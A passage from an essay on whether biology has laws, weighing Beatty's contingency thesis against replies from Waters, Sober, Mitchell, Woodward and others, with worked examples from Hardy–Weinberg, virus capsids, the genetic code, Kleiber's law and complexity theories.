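Beatty was replying to a draft by the philosopher Kenneth Waters. In the published version, *Causal Regularities in the Biological World of Contingent Distributions* (1998), Waters argues that Beatty conflates two kinds of generalization that biologists often express in one sentence. The textbook statement that the major arteries have a thick elastic layer that allows them to expand combines a claim about where elastic tissue occurs, which Waters calls a distribution, with a claim about how such tissue behaves, which he calls a causal regularity. Evolution can change the distribution.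 But even if arteries disappeared, a vessel rich in elastin, the protein that makes the tissue elastic, would still expand when the pressure inside it rose. The regularity also supports counterfactuals. Veins contain little elastin, but if they contained a lot, they would expand as arteries do.

Waters argues that Beatty has shown only that distributions are contingent. Evolution might not have given most sexual organisms Mendelian inheritance systems, but any system with the right internal make-up would still segregate genes fairly. A mouse whose sperm break this rule lacks that make-up, so Waters does not count it as an exception to Mendel's law, just as an eraser is not an exception to the generalization that copper conducts electricity.

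This is a good answer to the claim that nothing in biology approximates a necessary regularity, but it has a weakness. Waters admits that the sentences biologists use are, strictly speaking, false, since some vessels with plenty of elastin fail to expand because of age, injury or a genetic defect. He holds that the regularity behind such a sentence has no exceptions, and that the sentence only roughly identifies the kind of thing the regularity applies to. But then one can explain away any vessel that fails to expand by saying it was not of the right kind. Waters also concedes that it is hard to identify Mendelian inheritance systems except by the way they segregate genes, which comes close to the empty law that Beatty warned against. Finding their internal make-up would remove this problem, but it would also lead back to the chemistry.

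A generalization can be useful to biologists before they know the chemistry behind it or can state its conditions precisely. Long before anyone knew what genes were made of, Thomas Hunt Morgan and his colleagues established that fruit flies with two copies of a certain mutant gene develop white eyes, and they used this regularity to work out where genes lie on the chromosomes. Waters avoids the word "law" for such generalizations.

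### Sober's conditional law

In his 1997 paper, Sober tries to show that there must be non-contingent generalizations behind the contingent ones, whether or not anyone can state them. Suppose that certain conditions, I, obtained at a time t₀ and caused a generalization to hold from t₁ to t₂:

I (at t₀) → [if P then Q] (from t₁ to t₂)

For Mendel's law, P is being a sexual organism and Q is segregating genes 50:50. I includes the variation in the ancestral population, the fitness of each variant and much else. Sober grants that "if P then Q" is contingent on I. But consider a longer generalization:

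(L) If I obtains at one time, then "if P then Q" will hold afterwards.

Conditions I may have obtained by accident, but it does not follow that (L) is accidental. Beatty's own thesis is that evolution caused the generalization to hold, and when one event causes another, scientists expect some non-contingent generalization to connect them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that a claim that one event caused another does not imply a general law. Sober replies that she may be right about what the word "cause" means, but this gives scientists no reason to abandon the expectation.

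If strong contingency is real, (L) as it stands is false, because the same initial conditions, I, could have led to something else. Sober says that the argument works equally well with probabilities, in which case those conditions would give the later generalization a definite probability. The word "afterwards" also needs qualifying, because fair segregation of X and Y in the fruit flies presumably lasted only until a driving gene appeared. (L) must therefore either rule out such mutations or give the probability that the generalization survives for a certain time.

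Mitchell finds no logical error here but objects to how much the letter I conceals. It stands for everything that made fair segregation advantageous, and for the absence of any competing selection pressure, mutation, migration or run of chance that would have cancelled the advantage. These conditions are unstable, and a slight difference in them could produce a dramatically different result. She compares Fourier's law of heat conduction, according to which heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to how steeply the temperature changes:

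q = −k · dT/dx

Here q is the heat flow per unit area, k is the material's conductivity and dT/dx is the temperature gradient. Following Martin Carrier, Mitchell says that this law also depends on the universe not having reached a uniform temperature. That condition was arguably settled in the first three minutes after the universe began and is extremely unlikely to change, so physicists need not mention it. In her view, Sober has made the biological generalization's contingency less visible, as it is in physical laws, and has hidden the difference in how stable the conditions are. She bases her own account of laws on that difference.

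Fourier's law is an imperfect example because it remains true when the temperature is uniform. In that case dT/dx is zero, and the law correctly gives a heat flow of zero. It would have nothing interesting to describe if all temperature differences disappeared, but it would not be false, whereas a driving gene makes Mendel's law, as usually stated, false. Mitchell is still right that (L) is of little use to a biologist. It predicts nothing until someone specifies I, and a full specification might fit only one population in the history of life. If the specification included the state of every molecule, (L) would presumably follow from physics. Sober also considers whether (L) might be a mathematical truth.

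### Laws that hold by mathematics alone

Much of the theory of evolution does consist of mathematics, and the Hardy–Weinberg law is the simplest example. Suppose that a gene has two versions, A and a, and that 60% of the copies in a large population are A. If the organisms mate at random, the chance that an offspring gets A from both parents is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The chance that it gets one of each is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and the chance that it gets a from both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. When these offspring reproduce, those with two copies of A always pass on A, and those with one of each, the heterozygotes, pass it on half the time. The frequency of A in the next generation is therefore

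0.36 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.6

which is what it was before, as the law requires.

The 0.5 in this calculation is Mendel's law. Suppose instead that the heterozygotes pass on A 90% of the time, as they might if A were a strong driving gene. The frequency becomes

0.36 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 0.792

and after one more generation it is about 0.924. In general, if p is the frequency of A, q is the frequency of a, and heterozygotes pass on A in a proportion d of their gametes, the new frequency is

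p + pq(2d − 1)

While both versions are present, the frequency stays constant only if d is exactly one half. This formula is algebra, and no observation could refute it. But d is a product of evolution, and we have to observe a particular species to find out its value. The phrase "Hardy–Weinberg law" can therefore refer either to a mathematical result, which has no exceptions, or to an empirical claim about real populations, which has many. Beatty's argument concerns the empirical claim.

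Sober's main example is Fisher's theorem, which equates the rate at which fitness increases with the additive genetic variance in fitness. An asexual population, in which all the inherited variance counts, shows why the theorem is mathematics. Suppose half of a population of microbes grows at a rate of 0.3 per day and the other half at 0.1. The average is 0.2, and both types differ from it by 0.1, so the variance is 0.1², or 0.01. The faster type's share of the population at first rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.05 per day. Because the two growth rates differ by 0.2, the average growth rate rises by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per day, which equals the variance. Anything that multiplied at those two rates and passed them on unchanged would give the same result.

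For sexual populations the theorem needs further assumptions. Beatty notes that it fails in some cases of abnormal meiosis, the cell division that produces gametes. In such cases, a driving gene that harms its carriers can spread and make the population less fit. Sober accepts that the theorem holds only for certain kinds of populations.

He calls it a law even though it is mathematics. It refers to no particular place, time or individual, supports counterfactuals, and helps explain why populations change as they do. He compares the way it governs populations to the way Newton's laws govern particles. He argues that whether a process is lawful is a separate question from how we come to know the law. To avoid counting "bachelors are unmarried" as a law, he introduces process laws, which describe how a system of a certain type develops over time. Given the system's present state, a process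 law gives the probabilities of its possible states a fixed time later, whatever the date.

Sober says that he and Beatty do not disagree here, since both think that evolution has no empirical laws. That seems right, and it makes the question largely one of terminology. But there is a practical reason to require laws to be empirical. Plutynski (2023), in *Sometimes you ride the Pegasus, sometimes you take the road*, distinguishes models that explain how something could happen from descriptions of regularities that biologists have observed. The algebra of segregation explains how a harmful gene could spread through a population, but it took experiments on mice to find out that some genes have the necessary advantage. Calling both results laws makes it easier to forget that the algebra alone is not evidence that any mouse gene has this advantage.

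### The 60T rule for virus shells

Morgan's *Laws of biological design* (2010) offers Beatty a direct counterexample, a rule about the protein shells, or capsids, in which viruses carry their genes. According to the rule, which comes from a theory that Donald Caspar and Aaron Klug published in 1962, a spherical capsid consists of 60T protein subunits, where

T = h² + hk + k²

and h and k are whole numbers. The smallest values of T are 1, 3, 4 and 7, so the smallest capsids should have 60, 180, 240 or 420 subunits, and none should have 120 or 300. Morgan grants that the existence of spherical viruses is an accident of evolution. He argues that the rule is a distinctly biological law all the same, because any spherical virus that did evolve would have to fit it.

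Twarock and Luque (2019), in *Structural puzzles in virology solved with an overarching icosahedral design principle*, explain where the numbers come from. A virus has room for only a few genes, so its shell consists of many copies of the same protein. The most symmetrical arrangement is an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, which has 60 equivalent positions for the proteins. Caspar and Klug showed how larger shells could have nearly equivalent positions, with the proteins in clusters of five and six, like the pentagons and hexagons on a football.

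The number of pentagons follows from a theorem of Euler's, that in a closed solid of this kind the corners minus the edges plus the faces equal 2. Suppose that there are P pentagons and H hexagons and that three faces meet at every corner. Then there are (5P + 6H)/3 corners, (5P + 6H)/2 edges and P + H faces. When one puts these into the theorem, the hexagons cancel out and P/6 = 2, so there are always 12 pentagons. If one walks h hexagons in a straight line from the centre of one pentagon, turns through 60 degrees and walks k more to reach the next pentagon, the square of the direct distance between them is h² + hk + k², which is T. An icosahedral shell with that spacing has 10(T − 1) hexagons, and the number of subunits is

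12 × 5 + 10(T − 1) × 6 = 60T

The rule works well for many small viruses, but it has exceptions. Zimmerman, Rojas Labra and Reddy (2025), in *Comparative analysis of the extent of protein–protein interactions in icosahedral viral capsids*, examined 634 capsids, some of them engineered, from 39 families. Twenty-one of these capsids, from four families, have 120 subunits. Virologists label them "T = 2", although no whole numbers h and k give that value. The polyomaviruses have the spacing for T = 7 and so should have 420 subunits, but they have 360, because clusters of five occupy the places where the theory requires clusters of six. Twarock and Luque add Basilisk, a virus that infects bacteria. It has 540 copies of a major protein and 540 of a minor one. This total of 1,080 would require T = 18, which is also impossible.

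So the rule is false if it covers all spherical viruses. Morgan could say that it does not apply to the viruses that don't fit it, because their proteins do not occupy the nearly equivalent positions that Caspar and Klug assumed. But if the condition is that a capsid has icosahedral symmetry and consists of one protein in clusters of five and six on a hexagonal grid, then the count of 60T proteins follows from geometry, and no virologist could discover an exception.

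Twarock and Luque instead extend the theory. They apply the same construction to three other grids that combine hexagons with triangles or squares, which multiplies T by a fixed factor for each grid. On a grid of hexagons and triangles the factor is 4/3, and Basilisk, with h = 3 and k = 0, gets 4/3 × 9 = 12. This value can be tested, because Basilisk should then have about the same surface area as an ordinary T = 12 virus. The measured areas are 16,900 and 17,000 square nanometres. The shells with 120 subunits fit further variations, in which each tile represents more proteins or the tiles do not meet edge to edge.

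The extended theory describes viruses better, but it also allows many more structures. For two of its grids, Twarock and Luque know of no virus that uses the regular form. They suggest that mechanical stress may make some of the missing shells uncompetitive, or that biologists have not yet examined enough viruses. They also find that related viruses, such as Basilisk and herpes simplex, share the same type of grid. Geometry determines which grids are possible, but the grid a group of viruses uses seems to depend on its ancestry.

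Recent work on artificial shells makes the rule look even less distinctively biological. Lee, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026), in *Design of one-component quasisymmetric protein nanocages*, used computers to design proteins that curve slightly where they join. One design assembled itself into T = 3 shells with 180 subunits. Another, with a sharper curve, formed a mixture of cages with 78, 84 and 108 subunits, none of them a multiple of 60. Each of these cages has the 12 pentagons that Euler's theorem requires, plus 3, 4 or 8 hexagons, but lacks the symmetry of an icosahedron. The cages are not viruses, so they do not refute Morgan's law, but they show that the same geometry applies to shells that never evolved and that 60T depends on a symmetry that closed protein shells need not have.

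Even proteins are not necessary for some capsid patterns. In *Nonequilibrium assembly of Lennard-Jones particles on a sphere* (2026), simulated particles that simply attract each other at a distance and repel each other close up formed the T = 1 and T = 3 patterns. They did not form the T = 4 pattern, which the hepatitis B virus forms, so simple attraction and repulsion do not account for every capsid. The missing factor might be a feature of the virus's proteins or of the surroundings in which they assemble, but either way the rule would have to include it as a further condition.

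### Statistical laws of variation

All these attempts aim at a law without exceptions. Creath (2023), in *Biology as involving laws and inconceivable without them*, gives up that aim and argues that evolutionary theory contains at least two statistical laws:

- In any reproductive event, there is some chance of variation in heritable features.
- In any reproductive event, the chance of a major variation that can itself reproduce is much less than one. (A major variation is one that affects the features by which biologists assign the organism to its species.)

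If the first were false and all copying were perfect, no new species could arise. If the second were false, offspring would not resemble their parents enough for any species to last. Creath concludes that Darwin's explanation of the origin of species is inconceivable without such laws. He defines a law as a generalization, not necessarily true, that implies non-accidental connections among particular events. A law is biological if the events, individuals or processes it connects are biological, even if chemistry could ultimately explain the connection.

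These definitions make laws easy to find throughout biology. Creath's examples include the growth of embryos, sunflowers following the sun and a bull's tendency to poke back when poked. He does not claim that any of them is universal, and he agrees with Beatty that evolution would probably turn out very differently a second time. He thinks evolution is so contingent because these laws are statistical.

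Creath is right that evolutionary theory needs both claims, but it is less clear that they are the kind of laws Beatty says biology lacks. The first is extremely weak, since any chance above zero satisfies it. If it is guaranteed to hold, the reason is presumably physical, because molecules are always moving and no chemical copying process is perfectly reliable. The second is partly a matter of definition. Creath comes close to saying this when he remarks that without it there would be no reproduction in the usual sense. To the extent that it is empirical, it holds because organisms have evolved accurate ways of copying and repairing their DNA.

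### What makes a law biological

The versions of these generalizations that have no exceptions seem to owe this to mathematics, physics or chemistry, while the versions that depend on how organisms evolved either have exceptions or could have had them. Beatty's critics may reply that he wins by definition, because he assigns every successful law to another science. By the same reasoning, chemistry might have no laws either, if chemical laws follow from physics. Creath also has a point that a heartbeat remains a biological process however much of it chemistry explains.

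Beatty's test, whether explaining a generalization requires evolutionary reasoning, is somewhat less arbitrary than this suggests. One can reject it as a definition of biology, as Waters and Creath in effect do, and say that biology has laws that happen to follow from chemistry. But a biologist who wants to know whether a finding about one species will hold for another usually needs to know what evolved in each, and these laws do not contain that information. If a generalization did contain it, exceptions would be impossible only if evolution had to produce the same result from the same starting point and pressures.

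## Laws as a matter of degree

Mitchell rejects the assumption, shared by Beatty and most of his critics, that a generalization is either a law or an accident. In logic, a conclusion either follows from its premises or does not, and philosophers who modelled natural necessity on logical necessity treated it as all or nothing too. But every law of nature is logically contingent, and many also depend on conditions that just happen to hold. In her view, what matters is how contingent a generalization is and in what way. A later paper of hers, which Plutynski quotes, compares Mendel's law with Galileo's law of free fall. Both could have been false, but a single new gene can upset Mendel's ratio, while no comparably small change would upset Galileo's law.

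### Mitchell's three strategies

Mitchell distinguishes three ways of finding out whether biology has laws. One, the normative strategy, starts from a definition of a law and checks whether any biological generalization meets it. Beatty, Sober and Brandon use this strategy.

The paradigmatic strategy is to start from undisputed examples of laws, such as Newton's laws of motion, and check whether anything in biology resembles them. Martin Carrier used this method to conclude that biology has laws, since laws of physics also have conditions, restricted domains and idealizations. Mitchell objects that the method never explains what makes the examples laws. The method also makes two kinds of condition easy to confuse. Under Newton's first law, a body keeps its velocity if no force acts on it, and that condition is part of the law. The 50:50 ratio in Mendel's law exists only because of a particular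 evolutionary history, which is not part of the law.

The pragmatic strategy, which she favours, asks what scientists use laws for. Her answer is that laws give us reliable expectations about cases we have not examined. Ideally, we could detach a generalization from the evidence for it and rely on it anywhere. Biology rarely allows this, but a generalization can still be reliable if we know under what conditions it has held before. She therefore proposes to compare generalizations on several scales:

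- Stability is how widely and how long the conditions behind the generalization persist.
- Strength is how firmly those conditions determine the outcome, from a low probability to a single certain result.
- Accuracy depends on the purpose. A crude relation between a chemical and the death of insects may be enough to control a pest, but making bees more fertile may require much more detail.
- Simplicity can be worth some loss of accuracy. Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre, still works for navigation.

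She adds the level a generalization describes (predators and prey, for example, or the size of individual crickets) and whether people can do the calculations it requires.

A generalization can rank high on one scale and low on another. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is weak in her sense, because most smokers never get the disease, but smoking raises the risk in one population after another. Plutynski remarks that few people would call the claim a law of nature, although it is well enough established to support regulation of cigarette advertising.

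However, stability alone cannot separate laws from accidents. "No sphere of gold is a mile wide" presumably holds throughout the universe and always will. It would be more stable than almost any generalization in biology, but it gives us no reason to think that a mile-wide sphere of gold would fall apart.

### Woodward's invariance

James Woodward's notion of invariance deals with this problem. He asks whether a generalization would continue to hold if someone intervened on the things it describes. An intervention on one variable is a change that can affect a second variable only by way of the first. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but pushing its needle down does not cause one, so the relation between needle and storm is not invariant under this intervention.

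A spring is a simple example of a relation that does not break down. If it is stretched by a distance x, it pulls back with a force

F = kx

where k is its stiffness. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the spring pulls with 2 newtons when someone stretches it by 2 centimetres and with 4 newtons at 4 centimetres. At half a metre it may bend out of shape for good. As a universal claim about springs the equation is false, but within its range it correctly tells us what would happen if we pulled harder. That is enough, in Woodward's view, for it to explain why the force is what it is.

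The generalization about gold fails this test because anyone who collected enough gold could make it false, while the one about uranium passes. Woodward's account therefore has a threshold as well as degrees. A generalization that holds under no interventions on its variables explains nothing, however stable it is. Generalizations above the threshold differ in how many interventions and background conditions they hold under. Woodward later argued, in reply to the debate about biology, that invariance is the kind of stability that matters for explanation, and the gold example suggests that he is right.

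### Limited necessity and the meaning of "law"

Brandon reaches a similar view by considering field biology. Suppose biologists study a plant population for three years, find that its environment varies in a way that favours sexual over asexual reproduction, and have good reason to think this has been so for a hundred generations. The finding helps explain why most of the population's seeds are produced sexually. It also supports the counterfactual that a plant there would do worse if it produced all its seeds asexually, but it does not support such a claim about other organisms in other environments. Brandon concludes that contingent regularities have natural necessity and explanatory power within a limited range.

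The phrase "limited necessity" is coherent if we read it conditionally. As long as certain conditions last, the regularity is not a coincidence, and we can say what would happen if a plant were different.

Brandon still refuses to call such regularities laws. Using the word for everything from the algebra of Hardy and Weinberg to a pattern in one field would end the dispute, but he thinks it would blur the distinction between mathematical truths and products of evolution. We would also lose an explanation of why physicists and biologists experiment differently. Physicists wanted to build the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge particle accelerator that the United States never finished, to create conditions that exist almost nowhere else, where a fundamental law should still hold. Evolutionary biologists accept the extra labor and weaker control of field experiments because results obtained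 under artificial conditions may not apply in nature.

Mitchell agrees with this description of the two sciences but rejects the strict definition of a law. Few generalizations meet that definition even in physics, if any do, and it puts all the others into a single class, hiding the differences among them. She also rejects calling every generalization a law, because that would hide the same differences. On her scales, the two sciences still differ in how stable their generalizations are.

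This is a good reply to the worry about experiments but a weaker one to the worry about mathematics, because the scales suit empirical generalizations better than theorems. Plutynski asks where a theorem belongs on them. The Hardy–Weinberg result seems perfectly stable because it cannot fail, but it describes infinite populations, which don't exist. Biologists use it mainly as a baseline for detecting selection, drift or other influences on real populations. Plutynski suggests calling such results organizing principles, which set out what would follow under certain conditions.

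Marc Lange offers a compromise that keeps a sharp line between laws and other generalizations within each science. For instance, a generalization could count as a law of ecology if it holds in every case ecologists need to consider, which excludes cases where the sun stops shining. Plutynski doubts this works in practice, because the boundaries between fields shift and biologists often don't know which background conditions matter. If Plutynski is right, it is more useful to know how far a generalization extends than whether it is a law.

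### The genetic code

The genetic code is a product of evolution, yet almost all organisms share it. Cells build proteins by reading genes three letters at a time. Each of the 64 possible triplets, called codons, either specifies one of 20 standard amino acids or marks the end of the protein. Francis Crick suggested in 1968 that these assignments might be a "frozen accident". A mutation that changed the meaning of a codon would alter every protein whose gene contained that codon, often thousands at once, and would almost certainly be fatal. So even if the assignments were arbitrary at first, evolution could hardly change them later. The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner took such cases to show that a generalization can begin as a historical accident and later acquire something like the force of a law.

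The genetic code is probably not a pure accident. Similar codons tend to specify chemically similar amino acids, which limits the damage when a cell misreads one. In 1998 Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst compared the code with random alternatives and found that only about one in a million was better at limiting this damage.

The genetic code is not completely frozen. Biologists discovered in 1979 that human mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply most of its energy, read the codon UGA as the amino acid tryptophan, although the standard code treats it as a stop. Some single-celled ciliates read two of the three stop codons as glutamine. Several yeasts related to *Candida albicans* read CUG as serine instead of leucine. Biologists now know of dozens of such variants. Many occur in small genomes or involve rarely used codons, as one would expect from Crick's explanation, because these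 changes affect fewer proteins.

Researchers have also changed the code deliberately. In 2019 Jason Chin's group in Cambridge replaced more than 18,000 codons in *E. coli* with synonyms, so that the bacterium needed only 61 of the 64. In 2025 the group reported a strain that uses 57, after more than 100,000 replacements. Another team made bacteria with 61 codons read two freed serine codons as leucine. These bacteria resisted viruses because they misread the viruses' genes.

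Two generalizations about the genetic code differ in whether they hold under interventions in Woodward's sense. The first, that organisms use the standard code, has held for almost all life on Earth for billions of years, but it does not hold under interventions on the molecules that match codons to amino acids. The second is that in a cell with the standard molecules, changing a codon in a gene from GCU to GAU replaces alanine with aspartic acid in the protein. This holds in almost any species, which is why bacteria can make human insulin from a human gene. It would still be true of any cell with the standard molecules if every organism switched to a different code.

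Brandon points out that if we found life on Mars, we would be foolish to expect it to use our genetic code, unless we thought it shared an ancestor with life on Earth. By the same reasoning, the code's presence in so many species is mostly evidence of their common descent, and little evidence of what a second origin of life would produce.

### Kleiber's law

In the 1930s the physiologist Max Kleiber found that the metabolic rate of resting mammals and birds, B, rises with their body mass, M, roughly as

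B = B₀ × M^(3/4)

where B₀ is a constant. An animal with 10,000 times the mass of another then uses energy about 1,000 times as fast. Physiologists had expected metabolism to follow surface area, through which animals lose heat. That would make the exponent 2/3 and the increase only about 464 times. Even over such a large range of sizes, the two predictions differ by little more than a factor of two, so the choice of data matters a great deal.

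The 3/4 exponent holds only roughly. In 2003 Craig White and Roger Seymour corrected mammal data for body temperature, left out groups such as grazing animals whose digestion makes resting measurements unreliable, and found an exponent close to 2/3. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues found that no single exponent fits mammals well, because the slope gets steeper as the animals get larger. John DeLong and colleagues reported the same year that the exponent is about 3/4 for animals, about 1 for single-celled protists and close to 2 for bacteria. Small plants also have an exponent near 1.

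Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist offered the best-known explanation in 1997. They argued that the exponent comes from the geometry of the branching vessels that supply the body. In simplified form:

1. Capillaries, the smallest blood vessels, are the same size in all mammals, so metabolic rate is proportional to their number, N.
2. If the total cross-section of the vessels stays the same at each branching, the cross-section of the aorta, the largest artery, is proportional to N.
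3. If the network is to reach every part of the body, the length of the aorta is proportional to N^(1/3).
4. The volume of blood is then proportional to N × N^(1/3), or N^(4/3).
5. The volume of blood is also proportional to body mass, so N, and with it metabolic rate, is proportional to M^(3/4).

If this is right, the exponent depends largely on geometry, and any animal with such a network should have it. But step 2 is realistic only for large vessels, so the theory gives exactly 3/4 only in the limit of very large animals. It also doesn't obviously explain why bacteria, which have no blood vessels, have an exponent near 2. In 2022 White and colleagues proposed instead that the exponent results from natural selection on how animals divide energy between growth and reproduction. On that account, the exponent is a product of evolution, as Beatty would expect, though perhaps a very repeatable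 one.

Plutynski treats Kleiber's rule as a typical contingent generalization, which biologists use to predict and explain when other things are equal. It is simple and good enough for rough estimates across animals, but much less stable than a fixed exponent of 3/4 suggests. Its invariance is also uncertain, because we can't infer from a line drawn through many species how one mouse's metabolism would change if its mass doubled, and within a single species the exponent often differs from 3/4.

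### The zero-force law

Daniel McShea and Brandon proposed a different kind of law in their 2010 book *Biology's First Law*. According to their zero-force evolutionary law, wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase unless selection or some constraint prevents it. By complexity they mean how many kinds of parts an organism has, or how much its parts differ, not how well the parts work.

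Suppose two populations start with the same average tail length, and each population's average goes up or down by one unit at random every generation. The expected change in each average is zero, but the expected squared difference between them is 2t after t generations, so after 50 generations they typically differ by about 10 units. McShea and Brandon apply the same reasoning to parts of one body. If an animal has two identical segments and mutations affect them independently, the segments will tend to become different.

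Leonore Fleming and McShea tried to test the idea in fruit flies, according to Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's blog. They looked at the number of types, shapes and colours of the parts of laboratory-raised flies, and argued that complexity increases even without selection for it. This gives the idea some support, but geneticists keep mutant flies because they look unusual, and a fly with one odd part often counts as more complex for that reason alone.

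Sober and several colleagues answered with a rival law, that diversity and complexity do not change when no evolutionary causes act. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a cause. McShea and Brandon treat random drift as what happens when no force acts, whereas many biologists count it among the forces. Drift also makes separate populations diverge but tends to eliminate variation within each population, and mutation then has to replace that variation.

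Oberprieler (2025), in *Towards a Research Programme Aiming at Causes and Consequences of Reticulate Evolution*, objects that the zero-force law treats divergence as the default and leaves out mergers of lineages. Mitochondria, for example, descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells, and new species can arise when two existing ones hybridize. Such mergers add diversity and complexity. They count against taking the zero-force law as the one basic law of how life diversifies, though they do not refute it.

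The law seems to hold very widely because it is close to a truth about random change. Like the Hardy–Weinberg law, it gives the expected outcome when nothing interferes. For both laws, we still need observations to find out how often selection and constraints are weak enough for that expectation to matter.

### New laws of complexity and Lynch's criticism

Interest in whether evolution has a direction has recently revived. *On the evolutionary dynamics of complexity and consciousness* (2026) notes renewed arguments that the growth of complexity fits with the growth of entropy in thermodynamics. Two proposals from 2023 have attracted the most attention.

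One is the law of increasing functional information, from Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues. As Quanta Magazine (2025) recounts, the biologist Jack Szostak introduced functional information in 2003. It measures how rare it is for a structure to do a job at least as well as a given one does. If F is the fraction of all possible structures that do so, the functional information in bits is

I = −log₂ F

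If one RNA sequence in 1,024 binds a certain molecule at least as well as a given threshold, the functional information is 10 bits. If only about one in a million does, it is 20 bits. The proposed law is that functional information increases when many different configurations of a system undergo selection for some function. The law is meant to apply to minerals and stars as well as to living things.

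Quanta Magazine reports the criticism that the theory of increasing functional information is untestable and so of little use. Nobody can list every possible configuration of a cell, let alone work out which would function. The law may also be true by definition. If selection means keeping the configurations that work better, and those are rarer, functional information has to rise.

The other proposal is assembly theory, which Sharma and colleagues present in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution* as a framework that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joining steps needed to make it, if anything already made can be reused. The string ABABABAB has an index of 3 because it takes three joins: A to B, AB to AB, and ABAB to ABAB. In *The Physics of Causation*, Cronin and Walker (2026) give an index of 23 for Taxol,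 a compound from the bark of the Pacific yew. A gram of the bark contains about 10¹⁶ Taxol molecules. They argue that an object with such a high index could never be this abundant without selection.

To show this, they suppose that each step opens up b new possibilities and that, without selection, matter spreads evenly over all of them. In a sample of N objects, with an instrument that needs M copies to detect anything, the highest index one should find is about

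ln(N/M) / ln(1 + b) − 1

rounded down. Earlier experiments had found no molecule with an index above 13 in non-living samples. Cronin and Walker take N as 10²⁰ and M as 10,000, and choose b = 12 so that the formula gives 13. They then estimate that even with all the atoms in the observable universe the limit would be only about 71.

Because of how b was chosen, the agreement with experiment at 13 does not test the formula. Some reactions are also far more likely than others, so chemical possibilities are not all equally probable. In 2024 Hazen and colleagues calculated indices of up to 21 for clusters of atoms in two rare minerals, which suggests that a high index alone is not a reliable sign of life. Cronin and Walker hold that no laws exist outside objects and that the constraints on how an object can form are part of the object itself, so they are not offering a law in the traditional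 sense.

In *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory*, the evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch (2025) argues that both proposals ignore a century of evolutionary theory, fail to distinguish mutation from selection, and rely on numerical indices that are practically meaningless. Above all, he finds no evidence that natural selection relentlessly drives organisms toward greater complexity, and plenty of evidence against it.

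The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes some of this evidence in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025), on the website Why Evolution Is True. Eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus, have more complex ribosomes (the structures that build proteins) than bacteria, but do not build proteins faster or more accurately. Parasites often evolve simpler genomes, and animals have lost many of the reactions needed to make amino acids.

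Lynch attributes much of biological complexity to weak selection. His chapter *Cellular Complexity* (2022) describes how the genomes of animals and land plants independently accumulated DNA that has no function, uses energy and creates opportunities for harmful mutations. As in Kimura's neutral theory, the outcome depends on population size. Selection can remove slightly harmful DNA from a population of a billion microbes, but equally harmful DNA can spread by drift in a population of 10,000 large animals. On this account complexity can grow because selection fails to prevent it, which is almost the reverse of a law that selection increases functional information.

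This seems to be the most damaging part of the criticism, because it offers another explanation of the pattern the law is meant to describe. Lynch may overstate how rare the pattern is. Coyne, who otherwise agrees, objects to the claim that only a few lineages have become more complex, since most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

Wong, Bartlett and colleagues had already answered part of the objection when they defended the functional information law against Root-Bernstein's (2024) *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*. *Reply to Root-Bernstein* argued that complexity can increase while simple things remain common, so the survival of bacteria does not refute the law. But this reply does not address Lynch's point about causes, and the law predicts less when the claimed tendency is weaker.

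Assembly theorists can say that they use "selection" in a broader sense. Cronin and Walker define it as any process that reduces a set of options to those that persist, with natural selection on genomes as one example. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* adds that existing theories of evolution start from a system that is already alive, so they cannot describe how selection worked before there were genes. That is a reasonable motive for a broader concept, but such a concept does not replace the theory of mutation, drift and natural selection where there are genes. Jaeger (2024), in *Assembly Theory*, judges the theory useful for detecting certain constraints but finds that it provides no new explanation of evolution or natural selection.

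### Universal properties of cells

Kaneko (2026), in *Complex versus Complicated Systems Biology, Universality versus Detailed Modelling*, looks for regularities that would hold for cells in general, whatever their molecular details. This approach is modelled on statistical physics. Near certain phase transitions, very different materials behave alike, and their shared behaviour depends on only a few features, such as symmetry and dimension. Physicists say these materials belong to the same universality class.

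The main candidate for a law in biology concerns how cells respond to change. A cell contains thousands of kinds of molecules, so its state could in principle change in thousands of independent ways. Kaneko and a colleague simulated cells with about a thousand chemical components, let the network of reactions mutate, and selected the cells that grew fastest. When they put the evolved cells into many different environments, the concentrations of the components changed together, along only a few directions.

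The proposed explanation is that an evolved state must resist random disturbances, so the cell returns to it after being pushed in most directions. If the cell returned after a push in any direction, mutations could not alter it and evolution would stop. Change therefore remains easy along the few directions in which evolution has been moving. Responses to noise, new environments and mutations should all follow these directions.

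This would be an unusual exception to Beatty's pattern, because evolution produces the regularity, but the regularity may not depend much on which mutations happen to occur. Kaneko cautions that some genes respond in their own way to particular conditions, and that nobody has yet found a general procedure for showing that different biological models belong to one class. The experimental evidence is more encouraging, since measurements of gene activity in *E. coli* during laboratory evolution show the same reduction to a few directions, and researchers have used this reduction to predict some of the changes that evolve.

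## Experiments that repeat evolution from known starting points

Strong contingency is a claim about what would happen if evolution started again from the same point. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made this idea famous in his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to some moment in the distant past, erasing everything since, and replaying it. He expected a very different living world, and doubted that anything like humans would appear even in a million replays.

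In *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) follow a later paper of Beatty's in pointing out that Gould described two experiments. One restarts the tape from identical conditions, and the other changes some small detail at the start. If outcomes varied in the first experiment, that would be strong contingency. If they varied only in the second, that would be dependence on history, an effect of the different starting points that is compatible with biological laws. Experimenters tend to call strong contingency "chance" and dependence on history "contingency", so a paper with "contingency" in its title may offer Beatty less support than it seems to.

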